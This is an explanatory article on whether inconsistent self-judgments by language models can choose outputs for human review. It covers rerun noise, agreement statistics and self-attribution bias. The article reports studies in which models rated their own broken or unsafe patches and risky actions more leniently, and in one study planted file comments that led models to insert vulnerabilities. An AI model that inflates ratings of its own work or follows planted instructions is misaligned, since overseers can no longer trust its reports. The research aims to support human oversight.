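# When a model changes its mind about its own work: can unstable self-judgments flag outputs for human review?

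## What does it mean for a model to judge its own work twice?

Self-evaluation means asking a language model to assess its own output, which may be an answer, code, a document, or an action such as sending an email. Developers build this step into automated systems where no outside check is available. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes a change to a program and then reviews it, and a medical assistant that gives advice and then checks whether the advice included the relevant safety warnings.

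People still have to decide which outputs to check themselves. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* that experts may have to read everything if a model's confidence doesn't indicate whether it is right. Automation would then save little work. One way to choose that takes little effort would be to ask the model to judge each output twice and send a person the outputs on which the two judgments disagree.

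Suppose a coding model is asked to fix a bug from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from software projects, with tests that a correct fix must pass. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and, when asked, rates it 9 out of 10. Someone then pastes the patch into a new conversation with the same model, which rates it 4. These scores are invented, but the set-up is close to that of *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote SWE-bench patches and rated them from 1 to 10. On that paper's rubric, a 9 or 10 means that the patch is correct and should pass all tests robustly, while a 3 or 4 means that it is partly wrong or incomplete and fails most of them. The model has therefore made two incompatible predictions about how the same patch will do on the tests.

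### Turns, context and chance

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no separate memory of the exchange and relies only on what training left in its parameters and on its context, the text that arrives with the request. Chat systems divide the context into user turns, which hold what the person or program wrote, and assistant turns, which hold the model's replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which programs reach the company's Claude models, describes that interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program normally sends the whole history again with every request. The guide adds that earlier assistant turns can be written by the developer instead of Claude.

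"The model's own output" can mean text that the model generated or text that merely appears in an assistant turn. Khullar and colleagues vary the two separately. In their same-turn format, the user asks for a patch and a score in one request, and the model gives both in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. Their baseline format is a fresh context, in which the patch appears in a user turn of a new conversation, without the exchange that produced it. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same output more favourably when it appears as the model's own turn.

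They also distinguish on-policy tests, in which a model judges output it has just generated, from off-policy tests, in which it judges a fixed text from elsewhere. Much of the research on judgment stability had models judge text written by people or other models, so its results may not carry over to self-judgment.

Chance can also affect the scores. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, the default is 1.0, and results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. Users can't always lower the temperature, either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026),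 a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and Anthropic had already ruled out non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Some of the difference between the 9 and the 4 may therefore be due to chance, and the same prompt, sent again in the original conversation, might have produced a 6.

### Verdicts, scores and P(True)

A verdict is a choice between options, such as pass or fail, and a score is a number on a scale. Khullar and colleagues collected correctness and risk scores and, in one test, a verdict on whether to approve the code. A model can also write a probability in its output. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the judge a question and a named model's response and asks for a short analysis followed by a percentage to two decimal places.

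An older method reads the probability off the model's next-token predictions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), the probability that a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. They first put a question to the model, for instance who was the first president of the United States, and sampled an answer. A new prompt then repeated the question, gave the sampled answer as a "proposed answer", offered the options (A) True and (B) False, and stopped just before the letter. The probability that the model assigned to "(A)" at that point was P(True). *Inside-Out* (2025) spells out one way to compute it. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the raw values, or logits, that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, then, leaving the rest of the vocabulary aside,

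$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}.$$

Kadavath and colleagues expected models to have more trouble judging their own answers than human-written ones, because a model's samples may lie close to its own boundary between valid and invalid answers, or the model may be overconfident about them. They also noted that a model typically has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from other text in its context.

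P(True) helps to show what repetition can add. Suppose that the verdict is a single letter, that the model writes no reasoning before it, and that the software draws it at temperature 1. If P(True) is $p$, two independent draws disagree with probability

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

The chance that the two judgments differ is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 18% when $p$ is 0.9, and about 2% when $p$ is 0.99. In this simple case, rerunning the prompt only estimates $p$, so anyone who can read $p$ directly learns nothing more from the reruns.

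The simple case is getting rare, though. Reasoning models write out a line of thought before they answer, and different lines of thought can end in different verdicts, so no single next-token probability sums up the judgment. Providers also withhold token probabilities. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI reasoning models such as o3 on its Azure cloud service lists "logprobs" (the logarithms of token probabilities) as unsupported. Developers in a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, report the same restriction for much of the GPT-5 series, although GPT-5.1 still returned some values. A user who can't get the probabilities can still ask the model for its judgment several times and count how often it gives each verdict.

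### Counting disagreement

Instability is disagreement between two or more judgments of the same unchanged output by the same model. For verdicts the basic event is a flip, a change from one verdict to its opposite, and the flip rate is the share of outputs on which a flip happens. For two scores the natural measure is the absolute difference, $|s_1 - s_2|$, which is 5 for the patch above. For $k$ scores with mean $\bar{s}$ it is the variance,

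$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i - \bar{s})^2.$$

Scores of 9, 8, 9, 4 and 9 have a mean of 7.8 and a variance of 3.76, and five 9s have a variance of zero. With several verdicts, one can calculate the share that match the most common one. Mancoridis and Hitzig did this after running each of 200 test cases five more times with identical prompts and settings.

For their main measure, they ask a model to produce an output with some property, such as being a valid example of a concept, and then ask the same model whether the output has that property. This compares the model's judgment with what it was asked to write, whereas instability compares one judgment with another. They call their measure self-consistency, a term that more often refers to sampling several answers to one question and taking the most common.

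The flip rate depends on the pass mark used to turn scores into verdicts. With a pass mark of 7, a 9 followed by a 4 is a flip, and so is a 7 followed by a 6, although the score changed by only one point. A 10 followed by a 7 is not a flip, although the score changed by three points. A model whose scores are mostly close to the pass mark will flip often even if its scores change only slightly.

Two verdicts on one output can fall into four patterns.

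| First verdict | Second verdict | Consequence for review |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No warning; an error here has slipped through twice |
| Fail | Fail | Two warnings and no instability |
| Pass | Fail | A warning that the first verdict did not give |
| Fail | Pass | A warning that the second verdict does not repeat |

The fail-fail row shows why instability cannot replace the verdict. A patch that scores 3 both times is stable, so a rule that sent people only the unstable outputs would miss it. A more sensible rule is to review any output with at least one fail. Compared with acting on the first verdict alone, that rule adds only the pass-fail outputs, so the gain from asking again depends on how many of them are wrong. The first verdict already flags the fail-pass outputs, and a team has to decide whether a later pass is reason enough to skip reviewing them. If a pass-pass output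 is wrong and further judgments keep approving it, the error is stable, and asking the model again will not expose it.

### A wrong output and a wrong judgment

Khullar and colleagues use SWE-bench's official tests to determine whether a patch works. A patch that fails the tests is an output error, and a verdict that doesn't match the test result is a judgment error. A model that rejects a working patch has made only a judgment error, while one that rejects its own broken patch has made only an output error. A model that approves its own broken patch has made both errors, and this is the case human review most needs to catch.

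When a model flips its verdict on an unchanged patch, exactly one of the two verdicts must be wrong, because the patch either works or it doesn't. We can know this without running a test. But the model must be answering the same question both times, and that question must have a definite answer. If it judges first whether the patch fixes the bug and then whether the patch is ready to merge, "yes" and "no" can both be right. Even when one verdict must be wrong, the flip doesn't show which one, so we still don't know whether the patch works.

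Getting from a flip to an output error takes a further premise, namely that wrong outputs flip more often than right ones. That is plausible: a flawed patch contains something that the model might catch on one reading and miss on another. But a correct patch that solves the problem in an unusual way could just as well draw a pass one time and a fail the next. Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact:

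$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flip})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \frac{P(\text{flip} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{flip})}.$$

If right and wrong outputs flip equally often, both sides equal 1. Flips are then useless for finding bad patches, even though every flip marks a real judgment error.

### Lift, review budget and AUROC

The left-hand side of that equation is the signal's lift, the error rate among flagged outputs divided by the error rate among all outputs. Suppose a model has written 1,000 patches and 200 of them are broken. On a second judgment, it changes its verdict on 40% of the broken patches and 10% of the working ones. That flags 80 broken patches and 80 working ones, so half of the flagged patches are broken, compared with a fifth of all patches, and the lift is 2.5. The maximum possible lift depends on how common errors are. It is 5 in this example, and would be 2 if half of the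 patches were broken. Lift also doesn't show how many broken patches went unflagged, which is 120 here.

The review budget is the share of outputs that people have time to check. With a budget of 10%, the team in this example can read only 100 patches, so it needs a way to rank the 160 flips, perhaps by the size of the gap between the two scores. With a budget of 30%, it can read all 160 flips and choose another 140 patches by other means. Signals are only comparable at the same budget, because a signal that flags ten patches can easily have a higher lift than one that flags 160 and still flag far fewer buggy patches.

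AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the whole ranking instead of one cut-off. It is the probability that a signal ranks a random wrong output as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two broken patches have score gaps of 5 and 1, and two working patches have gaps of 2 and 0, the broken patch has the larger gap in three of the four possible broken-working pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A bare flip only sorts outputs into two groups, which leaves many ties. Its AUROC in the example with 1,000 patches is 0.65.

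AUROC doesn't measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, as Kadavath and colleagues point out in their glossary. A model that gave every right answer a 99% chance of being correct and every wrong answer 98% would have an AUROC of 1, even though its percentages would be badly misleading. For choosing what to review, the order of the outputs matters more than the percentages. But a signal with a good overall AUROC can still put outputs that don't need review at the very top of the list, and a small review budget covers only the top.

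### Four ways to ask again

A plain rerun sends the same judging prompt a second time. Only random sampling can change the verdict, so its flip rate is the noise floor for every other comparison. If 8% of verdicts flip on a plain rerun and 11% flip after a change to the prompt, the change accounts for roughly three of those 11 percentage points.

In a fresh context, the model judges the output outside the conversation that produced it. The wording of the prompt often changes slightly too. Khullar and colleagues ask the model to rate "your patch" in their same-turn prompt, but introduce "a proposed code patch" in their fresh-context prompt. To control for such details, they also tried telling the fresh-context judge that another model had written the work, or instructing it to be fair.

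A reworded question changes the wording of the prompt but keeps the surrounding context the same. It might ask whether the patch contains a bug instead of whether it is correct, or list "fail" before "pass". Some rewordings also test for a habit of saying yes, which Mancoridis and Hitzig call endorsement bias. A model that answers yes to both "is it correct?" and "does it contain a bug?" has flipped.

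In a challenge, the user replies to the verdict in the same conversation, either asking whether the model is sure or asserting that the verdict is wrong. The model's context then includes its earlier verdict and a hint that the user would like a different one, so a change may reflect a second look at the code or deference to the user.

The scores of 9 and 4 came from one run in the original conversation and one in a fresh context. Chance, the missing conversation and the change from "your patch" to "a proposed code patch" could each have contributed to the five-point difference. Separating their effects would require running both prompts repeatedly and testing a version of the fresh-context prompt that keeps the word "your".

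## How often do judgments change when nothing relevant has changed?

If a patch scores 9 in one conversation and 4 in another, we can't tell whether the difference is informative until we know how often simply rerunning the judge changes its verdict. Two studies reran judges at temperature 0 on versions of the same benchmark and found that between 0.13% and 21.2% of verdicts changed. That range is partly due to differences in the judges, tasks, settings and methods of counting changes.

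Nearly all of the judges in rerun studies assessed text they hadn't written. Most also made pairwise comparisons, reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one or declaring a tie. A model that rates its own patch has a different task, so the numbers are a better guide to where noise comes from than to how much to expect in self-judgment.

### Agreement beyond chance

Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it assesses the same items again under the same conditions. The obvious measure is the share of items that get the same verdict both times, but this share can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two labels, one of which makes up 95% of all verdicts. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time ($0.95^2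 + 0.05^2$), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect from shuffling the same verdicts at random among the items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. With two possible verdicts, $D_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of passes across both runs.

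Suppose a model judges 100 patches twice and changes its verdict on 10 of them. Raw agreement is 90% in every row of this table.

| Pass both times | Fail both times | Changed | Share of passes | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 95% | 0.095 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the model never fails the same patch twice. If the changes go equally in both directions, a team that reviews every failed patch would read five patches after the first run and five others after the second.

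The noise floor is 10% in all three rows, so alpha doesn't replace the flip rate. The flip rate is the share of outputs that would be flagged by chance alone if every changed verdict triggered a review, while alpha measures how well the verdicts distinguish one output from another. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat an alpha of 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) accepts 0.7 for a related coefficient, a level at which 30% of the variance is measurement error. These thresholds are conventions for when to trust a score, and they don't establish when a changed score is a warning.

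### One benchmark, two very different answers

In MT-Bench, judges compare two chatbots' replies to 80 two-turn questions. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each on 761 of these comparisons. Alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

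In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) got far higher figures on the same benchmark. They reran 17 judges three to five times and found alphas from 0.888 to 0.992. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size as Haldar and Hockenmaier's least reliable judge, reached 0.954. The most obvious possible cause is temperature, which was 0.6 in the earlier study and 0 in the later one. Norman and colleagues also turned off or reduced built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it. Neither team varied these settings one at a time on MT-Bench, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

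Norman and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers and counted how often the verdict changed. They repeated both tests on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, labeled for objective correctness. Results for a selection of their judges show that the two measures are only loosely related.

| Judge | Alpha, MT-Bench | Alpha, JudgeBench | Changed by order, MT-Bench | Changed by order, JudgeBench |
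|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.896 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.906 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| Mean of all 17 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest alpha in the study, yet on JudgeBench more than a third of its verdicts depended on which answer came first. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability, because reruns keep the order fixed. Order effects are therefore a systematic bias, and they count as noise only in studies that shuffle the answers between runs. A model judging a single patch has no second answer to swap, so the closest equivalent is changing the order in which the prompt lists "pass" and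 "fail", which is a form of rewording.

### What counts as a change

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The mean flip rates were 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The flip rate is the share of verdicts on a question that differ from the most common one, not the chance that a rerun changes the verdict. If only two verdicts occur on a question and a share $m$ of them are in the minority, two runs disagree with probability $2m(1-m)$, which is at least $m$ and can be nearly twice as much. An average flip rate of 14% therefore means that between 14% and 24% of reruns would disagree, depending on how the minority verdicts are distributed across the questions.

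The rate of changed verdicts varied widely between questions. The medians were only 4% and 6%, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning question, meaning that its most common verdict made up only 44% of the total. A rate above 50% was possible only because the judge could also declare a tie. As a stress test, Yagubyan had chosen pairs in which both answers were good. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the rates include order effects as well as rerun noise.

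*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often verdicts differed between pairs of runs. Four judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from real user requests. Each judge repeated the comparisons for a total of ten runs at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.16%, roughly 40 times as many. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, changed 4.94%.

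Gemini's 4.94% disagreement rate averages many comparisons whose verdicts never changed with a few whose verdicts changed often. Over ten runs, the verdict changed at least once in 12.5% of comparisons, and in those comparisons about 40% of run pairs disagreed. A rule that flags every output with a changed verdict would therefore flag about 5% of comparisons after two runs and 12.5% after ten, even though neither the answers nor the judge had changed. A team that adds reruns needs to review more outputs or use a stricter rule.

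Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a much higher rate when GPT-4.1 compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 prompts in a newer version of Arena-Hard. Although Yorke fixed the model version, set the temperature to 0 and did all the main runs on one day, 21.2% of outcomes changed between a win, a loss and a tie. Only 2.0% of outcomes switched from one winner to the other, and the other changes were to or from a tie.

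These changes barely affected the overall score because they mostly cancelled out. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in the three runs. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

Yorke also used a separate run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer. Outcomes changed on 43.4% of the prompts where the judge showed no preference in that run, and on about 5% of those where its preference was strongest. In a pass-or-fail judgment, the equivalent close calls are outputs near the pass mark. These figures don't show whether those outputs are also the most likely to be wrong.

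### Where the noise comes from

Temperature is the easiest cause to test. When Yagubyan lowered it from 1 to 0, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, though shuffled answer order could also explain some of them. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score student essays three times each at temperature 0.7, and attributes most of the variation between repeats to temperature.

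A lower temperature doesn't make the judge more accurate, however. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had their three judges check news summaries for factual errors, and turning sampling off lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. They attribute this to the loss of variation, but the drops are no larger than the ordinary spread between single runs, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy barely changed. Where a provider fixes the temperature, the noise floor is the variation at the default setting.

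Some noise can remain at temperature 0 because the token probabilities can shift slightly. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and a server may change the order depending on how many requests it processes together. Some models also pass each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and the choice can depend on which other requests are running. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output may then change too. Ayyagari lists these mechanisms, along with hardware changes, as hypotheses and didn't isolate any of them. They fit an earlier result by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), which Yorke cites, that open-weight judges run on local machines at temperature 0 didn't vary at all.

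Longer replies give such differences more chances to matter. In Yorke's experiment, prompts that asked for reasoning before the verdict had rerun rates of 17.7% to 21.2%, against 2.0% to 7.0% for prompts that asked for the verdict alone. The shorter prompts also dropped some other instructions, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Without reasoning, the judge also called more ties, 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5% in the main comparison, so some of the extra stability may come from calling close cases ties every time.

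A provider can also replace the model behind a name. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that every version change shifted the average essay score, in one case by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. This shows how much an unnoticed replacement could matter, but the versions were openly different, so it doesn't show how often such replacements happen. Yorke has a small piece of evidence on that question. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers in May and August 2026, under a name that didn't fix the version, and about 19% of outcomes changed, no more than between runs on a single day in October.

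### Why there is no universal threshold

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly repeatable in Ayyagari's test, but on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that ten judges had a higher alpha and that about 4% of Haiku's individual verdicts differed from the majority. The two studies used different questions and prompts. Norman and colleagues also disabled the reuse of stored replies. Ayyagari did not, and notes that occasional reuse could have lowered the measured rates. GPT-4.1's repeatability also varied between tests. At temperature 0, its chance-corrected agreement with itself was 0.955 on MT-Bench, 0.891 on JudgeBench and 0.763 in Yorke's experiment, which used a slightly different coefficient and two deliberately well-matched models. There is little reason to expect a noise floor measured for one combination of model, prompt, task and server to hold when any of these changes.

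The rating scale matters as well. Yagubyan had the same two judges score each answer 50 times from 1 to 10, and the scores for a given answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Two independent scores would then rarely differ by more than about 1.7 points, so the five-point gap between 9 and 4 looks well beyond chance. But those answers averaged above 9, which left little room for higher scores, and scores for a half-working patch in the middle of the scale could easily vary more. Judges also use the scale differently. Ayyagari's judges gave one set of MT-Bench answers average scores from 7.64 to 9.58, so a pass mark of 8 would be close to one judge's average and far below another's.

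Narrower questions might reduce the noise. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a judge answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each piece of work, such as whether a patch removed the old definitions it replaced. Each question leaves less room for interpretation than a single score for quality. But the overall verdict can still be unstable, because the work must satisfy every required item. Suppose a good answer faces ten such items and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each, independently of the others. Two runs would disagree on any one item about 2% of the time, but on the overall verdict about 17% of the time.

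The noise floor of one prompt is also not enough when the aim is to compare two. Suppose that a model passes a patch with probability $p_1$ under the original prompt and $p_2$ in a fresh context. Yorke's method takes the rate of disagreement between the two prompts and subtracts the average of their own rerun rates. For a pass-or-fail verdict with independent runs, this gives

$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) - \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big] = (p_1-p_2)^2.$$

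If the chance of a pass falls from 0.9 under the first prompt to 0.6 under the second, the two prompts give different verdicts 42% of the time. Rerunning the first prompt changes the verdict 18% of the time, and rerunning the second changes it 48% of the time. The average is 33%, so the excess is 9 percentage points. Subtracting only the first prompt's noise would give 24 points, and subtracting only the second's would give minus 6. Modest shifts are hard to detect because they add little disagreement. This 30-point drop in the chance of a pass adds only 9 points, and by the same formula a 10-point drop adds just 1.

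Small tests will miss effects of that size. With 200 outputs, a measured flip rate of 8% has a 95% margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so a rate of 11% after a prompt change could be noise. Yorke's estimate of 21.2%, from about 500 prompts and three runs, still has an interval of 18.4% to 24.1%.

A few of these judges assessed their own model's work. GPT-4o-mini was one of Yagubyan's two judges and also wrote one answer in each pair. Ayyagari's judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also among the ten models whose answers the judges compared with the baseline. But those answers came from a fixed set, and the published rates pool them with other models' work. To find the noise floor for a model that has just written a patch, a team would have to rerun its own judging prompt on its own model's patches, in the conversation where the model wrote them.

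## Does a model judge its work differently once it has left the conversation that produced it?

The example patch that scored 9 and then 4 got the 4 in a new conversation. There is good evidence that models tend to score their own broken patches lower in a new conversation, but it is much less clear that they also find more of the mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested whether waiting before the second judgment makes a difference by itself.

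### What "later" means for a model

A delay can make a person's second opinion more independent of the first. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either straight away or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the original data, the mean squared error of the average was 8% lower than that of the first guess in the immediate group and 18% lower in the delayed group.

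Averaging helps more when the two guesses are wrong in different ways. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the two guesses, the mean of their product is

$$\overline{e_1e_2} = 2\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{average}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{MSE}_1+\mathrm{MSE}_2\right).$$

Dividing this by $\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}_1\,\mathrm{MSE}_2}$ gives a similarity of 1 for identical errors and 0 for unrelated ones. In the original experiment, the similarity was 0.70 for immediate second guesses and 0.55 for delayed ones.

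When Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 611 students, the similarity again fell, from 0.80 to 0.69, but the benefit of waiting was less clear. Averaging helped more after three weeks than it did at once when measured against the second guess, but not against the first. The original data showed the opposite pattern, with a significant benefit from the delay only against the first guess.

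A fresh context contains nothing of the earlier exchange, so a language model, unlike a person, needs no time to forget it. But the model's parameters stay the same, so any mistaken belief from training will still be there, whereas a person might have learned something in the meantime.

"Judging again later" can mean several things for a model. The model may no longer have access to the conversation that produced the work. If the conversation continues, the model may have more to read, such as a first review or a user's comments. Or the provider may have replaced the model under the same name, so that a different model is judging the work.

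Time could still matter indirectly, through the servers. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. The scores showed no drift, but they rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-reply averages. Averaging removes most of the chance variation between replies, so if the ten replies were otherwise independent, the cycles would explain only 2% or 3% of the variance between individual replies. *GardenBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs the same tasks every day, also recorded daily fluctuations, mild for Claude Opus 5 and pronounced for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

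Both of these studies measured how well models solve problems, not how they judge their own solutions. Yorke did study judgments, comparing GPT-4.1's verdicts in May and August, and found no extra change over time, but the verdicts were on other models' answers.

### The same patch inside and outside the conversation

Khullar and colleagues tested how the conversation affects self-ratings in ten models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For code correctness, they chose SWE-bench issues that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote patches and then rated them in the same-turn, previous-turn and fresh-context formats.

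In a second test, on security, the researchers planted comments in the project files with instructions to introduce a vulnerability. They kept only the cases in which the model did so, so every patch was unsafe. The models rated each patch's risk and recommended whether to approve it, block it or escalate it to someone else. In two further tests, models rated the risk of actions, first in a simulated computer environment and then in scenarios where a model with email tools could leak confidential documents.

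Across these four tests, models tended to rate work as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own turn. In one setting, this raised approval of unsafe patches about fivefold. In the computer tests, a few actions that scored 9 or 10 for risk in a fresh context scored 0 when the model rated them as its own. These reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. Chance alone would have produced about the same number in each direction.

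On SWE-bench, the inflation was concentrated on wrong patches. Part of the reason may be the scale, since a working patch rated 9 can gain only one point while a broken patch rated 4 can gain six. This inflation narrows the gap between good and bad patches and makes a high self-rating less informative, whereas raising every score by the same amount would not affect the ranking of patches.

Claude Sonnet 4 was worse at telling working patches from broken ones when the patches were its own. Its AUROC on its own patches was 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format, compared with 0.99 in both formats for patches from elsewhere. Counting ties as half, it scored a broken patch above a working one in about 11% of same-turn pairs when the patches were its own, and in about 1% when they weren't. A developer who tested the judge only on a fixed set of patches from elsewhere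 would overestimate how well it works on its own output.

This comparison changes who wrote the patches but keeps the format the same, so it doesn't measure the benefit of moving a given patch to a fresh context. The broken patches in one set may also have been easier to spot. In the cross-model tests, models working in a fresh context rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches. The leniency appeared when the patch was in the judge's own turn, and it often disappeared if another model had written the patch. The strongest effect therefore required both that the judge had written the patch and that the patch was in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues leave open what in the model causes this effect.

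The bias was weaker outside coding and tool use. In one off-policy test, ten models rated the harmfulness of fixed essays, and seven were harsher on average when an essay was presented as their own. Varying Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget in the security test had no consistent effect on the bias. The tasks were short, and an agent that has worked through hundreds of turns may behave differently.

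### Telling the model who wrote it

The prompts that produced the 9 and the 4 also differed in wording, and Khullar and colleagues tested the effect of stated authorship separately. They gave models identical insecure patches in a fresh context and told each model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average risk scores typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions. The word "your" is therefore unlikely to explain much of a five-point drop.

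Stated authorship plays a larger role in another experiment. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible in the model's earlier turn or replaced by "xx". The second prompt also contained advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

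Averaged over all the advice conditions, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. In an easier task, it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had put in its turn, so it wasn't merely copying. But when they told the model that the visible answer came from another model, it changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%).

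These results are compatible with those of Khullar and colleagues. Telling a model that it wrote a patch may not create the bias in a fresh context, even though telling it that someone else wrote an answer may remove the bias from an existing conversation. The tasks also differ, because Kumaran and colleagues had the model answer a question again rather than score or judge finished work.

When the advice was blank and the first answer was hidden, the model sometimes changed its answer because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. Making the first answer visible eliminated those changes. A model asked twice in the same conversation may therefore seem consistent only because its first answer is visible, which would hide the instability that is supposed to serve as a warning. Two separate runs from the same starting point avoid this problem because neither contains the other's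 verdict.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also let an error in its own reply stand even though it would correct the same error in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures this by planting identical errors in both places. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. The wrong answer appears either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, in which case the model starts a new reply.

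If $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer in each condition, the blind spot is

$$1-\frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial slips to mistakes in multi-step mathematics. Two closed models that could be tested this way, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

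The researchers supplied the errors, didn't ask the model to check anything, and counted a model as failing if it ended its reply after "3". The result therefore doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. The two conditions also differ both in who appears to have written the error and in whether the model continues a reply or begins a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two factors.

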